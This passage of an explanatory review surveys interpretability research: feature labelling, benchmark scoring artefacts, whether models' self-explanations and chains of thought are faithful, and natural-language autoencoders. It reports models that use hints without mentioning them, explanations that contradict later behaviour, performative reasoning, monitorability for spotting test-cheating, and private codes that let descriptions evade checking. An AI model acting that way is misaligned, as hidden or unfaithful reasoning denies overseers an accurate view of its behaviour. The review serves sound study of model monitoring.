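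When Zhang and Wang asked for longer labels in a test on 28 autoencoders, the features that account for the most activity still scored lower on average than the rest. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, instead shortened labels by replacing English with a compact notation. It has symbols for an exact word, any form of a word and any member of a category, and these can be combined or limited to a context. The typical label was 41 characters long, compared with 55 and 139 for two standard methods that write in English, and it was about as accurate.

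Short labels can do as well as long ones if the extra words add little information. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), one feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs", but texts written to fit that label didn't activate it. The feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles, which takes no more words to state. Another feature's label was about web development, but the feature responded to code in the programming language Dart. In both of these selected cases, the better label was more specific rather than just longer.

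A label can also be too specific. Boggust and colleagues point out that different tests favour different faults in a label. Narrow labels score well when the test is to write new text that activates the feature, because any text that fits the label will work, but a test of recognising all the passages that activate the feature favours broad labels, which miss few of them.

They also gave labels for 12 features to 24 AI experts, who had to write three phrases that would activate each feature and one similar phrase that wouldn't. On nine of the 12, the experts did at least as well with the compact notation as with the English labels. One feature responded to "expected to", and its English label added that the phrase is often used to indicate anticipation. A participant took this as a requirement and wrongly expected "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" not to activate the feature.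 But the compact label was too short for a feature that responded to days of the week in full sentences. It mentioned only the days, so many people wrote just "Monday", which activated the feature weakly.

The compact labels also grew longer and more abstract in later layers of the models. Boggust and colleagues take this as a sign that later features are more complex. This is one of the few cases where an explanation's length seems to follow the complexity of what it explains, although the language model that writes the labels may also write longer ones when it fails to identify the right concept.

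All these scores depend on the test data. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that OpenAI's benchmark lists the passages with the highest activity first. A rule that ignores the label and predicts activity in the first five passages scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. In a separate test, Chen built new passages to remove a different clue based on position. On these, one scoring model scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it used the labels.

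These labels describe only when a feature is active, so they can make two features with the same effect look unrelated. Zhang and Wang found two features in Pythia-160M, one active mainly on "the" and the other on possessive words such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Adding either feature's output to the network raised the score of the word "aim", and the two features' overall effects were nearly the same.

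### A model's explanation of its own answer

Language models can also explain themselves. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. They studied 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on questions about topics like heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

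In a typical question, a model reads a patient's details, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. The researchers then pick another patient from the same data set who differs in at most two details, such as age and blood pressure. Another language model, the predictor, guesses the first model's answer for the new patient, once after seeing only the original question and answer, and once after also seeing the explanation. The researchers used 7,000 such pairs and five predictors.

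The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the score is 10/30, or 33%. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average score was much higher for diabetes (42.8%) than for moral dilemmas (6.0%). Models can't reach 100%, because they don't always give the same answer to the same question. For one Qwen model that scored 35.6%, the highest possible score was 77.8%.

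In 5% to 15% of cases, an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It went straight, and explained that it follows a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to the principle it had given.

These results are evidence of behavioural faithfulness, because the researchers checked only whether the explanations predict outputs. The model that claimed to carry the one would do very well on this test.

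Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The second model had no access to the first one's reasoning, yet its explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit to predictors. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a sensible reason for the answer, which another model can supply.

The models' own explanations were still better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That may be right, but a model could also do better because the same learned habits shape both its explanations and its later answers. A model that has learned to give weight to age will tend to mention age and respond to it, even if its explanation doesn't describe how it reached the first answer. Swapping internal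 values, as in the tests on circuits, would help separate these possibilities.

### Long chains of thought

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they used chains of thought in place of the explanations. There is more reason to expect mechanistic faithfulness from a chain of thought than from an explanation written afterwards, because the words the model has already written become input for what it writes next. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a chain faithful if the information that determines the answer passes from the question through the written steps, and unfaithful if the model can bypass those steps.

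A longer chain of thought can include more of the model's steps, but also text that doesn't affect the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined nine models on seven sets of problems and estimated from their internal activity when each had reached an answer. The models often kept writing reasoning steps after that point. A reader would have no reason to think these later steps matter less than the earlier ones.

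The evidence on the length of reasoning chains seems contradictory. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an ongoing debate. One team suggested that penalising long answers makes models less faithful, while researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that unfaithful chains are usually longer than faithful ones. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that longer chains were easier to monitor.

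The two companies measured different things. The Anthropic team put hints in the questions and looked for cases in which a model used a hint without mentioning it, a method that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also describes. A chain that leaves out a hint the model used fails this test, however much else it contains. The other company measured monitorability, which is whether someone reading the chain can detect a particular kind of behaviour, such as cheating on a test. One revealing remark may be enough for that, so an unfaithful chain can still be monitorable, and a longer chain has more chances to include such a remark. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research showing that the reverse also happens, with models that seem faithful but are hard to monitor because they omit key factors.

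The comparisons can differ as well. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model writes 500 words on easy questions and mentions a hint 60% of the time, but writes 2,000 words on hard ones and mentions it 30% of the time, and that letting it write twice as much raises these rates to 70% and 40%. Comparing chains written under the same length allowance would show that longer ones are less faithful, but comparing the two allowances would show that more writing helps. The survey reports that models are more prone to unfaithfulness on difficult problems, which also tend to need more writing.

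If difficulty explains part of the pattern, a chain's length is a poor sign of whether it is faithful. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found no simple relationship between length and faithfulness in two models, although it tested only whether the confidence a model expressed matched estimates of its actual confidence. Whether the model needs the written steps may be a better sign. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites earlier findings that chains tend to be faithful when the model can't do the task without them.

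### Turning activity into text and back

Labels describe one feature at a time, and a model's own account may not match what happens inside it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to get readable text directly from a model's internal activity. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two additional language models. The verbaliser receives the model's activity at one point and writes a description of it. The reconstructor estimates the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the estimate is close to the original activity.

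This method doesn't require anyone to supply correct descriptions, which is an advantage because nobody knows what they are. Anthropic's post *natural language autoencoders* reports that the method's descriptions were uninformative at first and improved as the reconstructions did. The company has used the method to look for things its model Claude may be "thinking" but not writing.

The text is much easier to read than a list of 50 active features, but the full explanation is far more complex. As a two-part code, the message is a few sentences long, and the receiver needs an entire language model to decode it. If the text is wrong, the fault is hard to trace because the verbaliser is as difficult to inspect as the model it describes.

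Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activity. If the verbaliser writes "a poem about the sea" whenever the model is processing tax law, and the reconstructor has learned what this phrase stands for, the reconstruction will be accurate even though the description is false. Training doesn't penalise such a code as long as both networks use it.

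There is some evidence for this gap between identifying and describing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an early system of this kind, built by Chalnev. Its descriptions picked out the right activity from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear classifiers that read the activity directly were better at sorting it into categories. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) separates the score from the reconstructor trained with the verbaliser from the score from an independent one. This should help expose a private code, because a reconstructor that never learned the code would take "a poem about the sea" literally. The paper also checks each claim in a description separately, since one false claim may appear among several true ones.

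Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with more training, descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details and more badly written text. A reader who noticed only the better predictions might trust the unsupported details as well.

That paper traces part of the problem to asking for a single best guess. Suppose one description implies that a number in the model's activity is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and another implies that it is equally likely to be anywhere between about −1.73 and 1.73. For both, the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so a reward based on that error is the same for both descriptions. The paper proposes Flow-NLA, which rewards a description for the whole range of activity it implies. In tests on three families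 of models, Flow-NLA kept the improvement in predictions and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

Even a true description of this kind covers only the model's activity at one point. It might show that the model represents Texas when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, but not how the model got from Dallas to Texas or whether it then used Texas to reach Austin. Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a variant that would describe what happens between two layers. For now, to find out whether the model uses what a description mentions, researchers still have to change the activity and see whether the answer changes.
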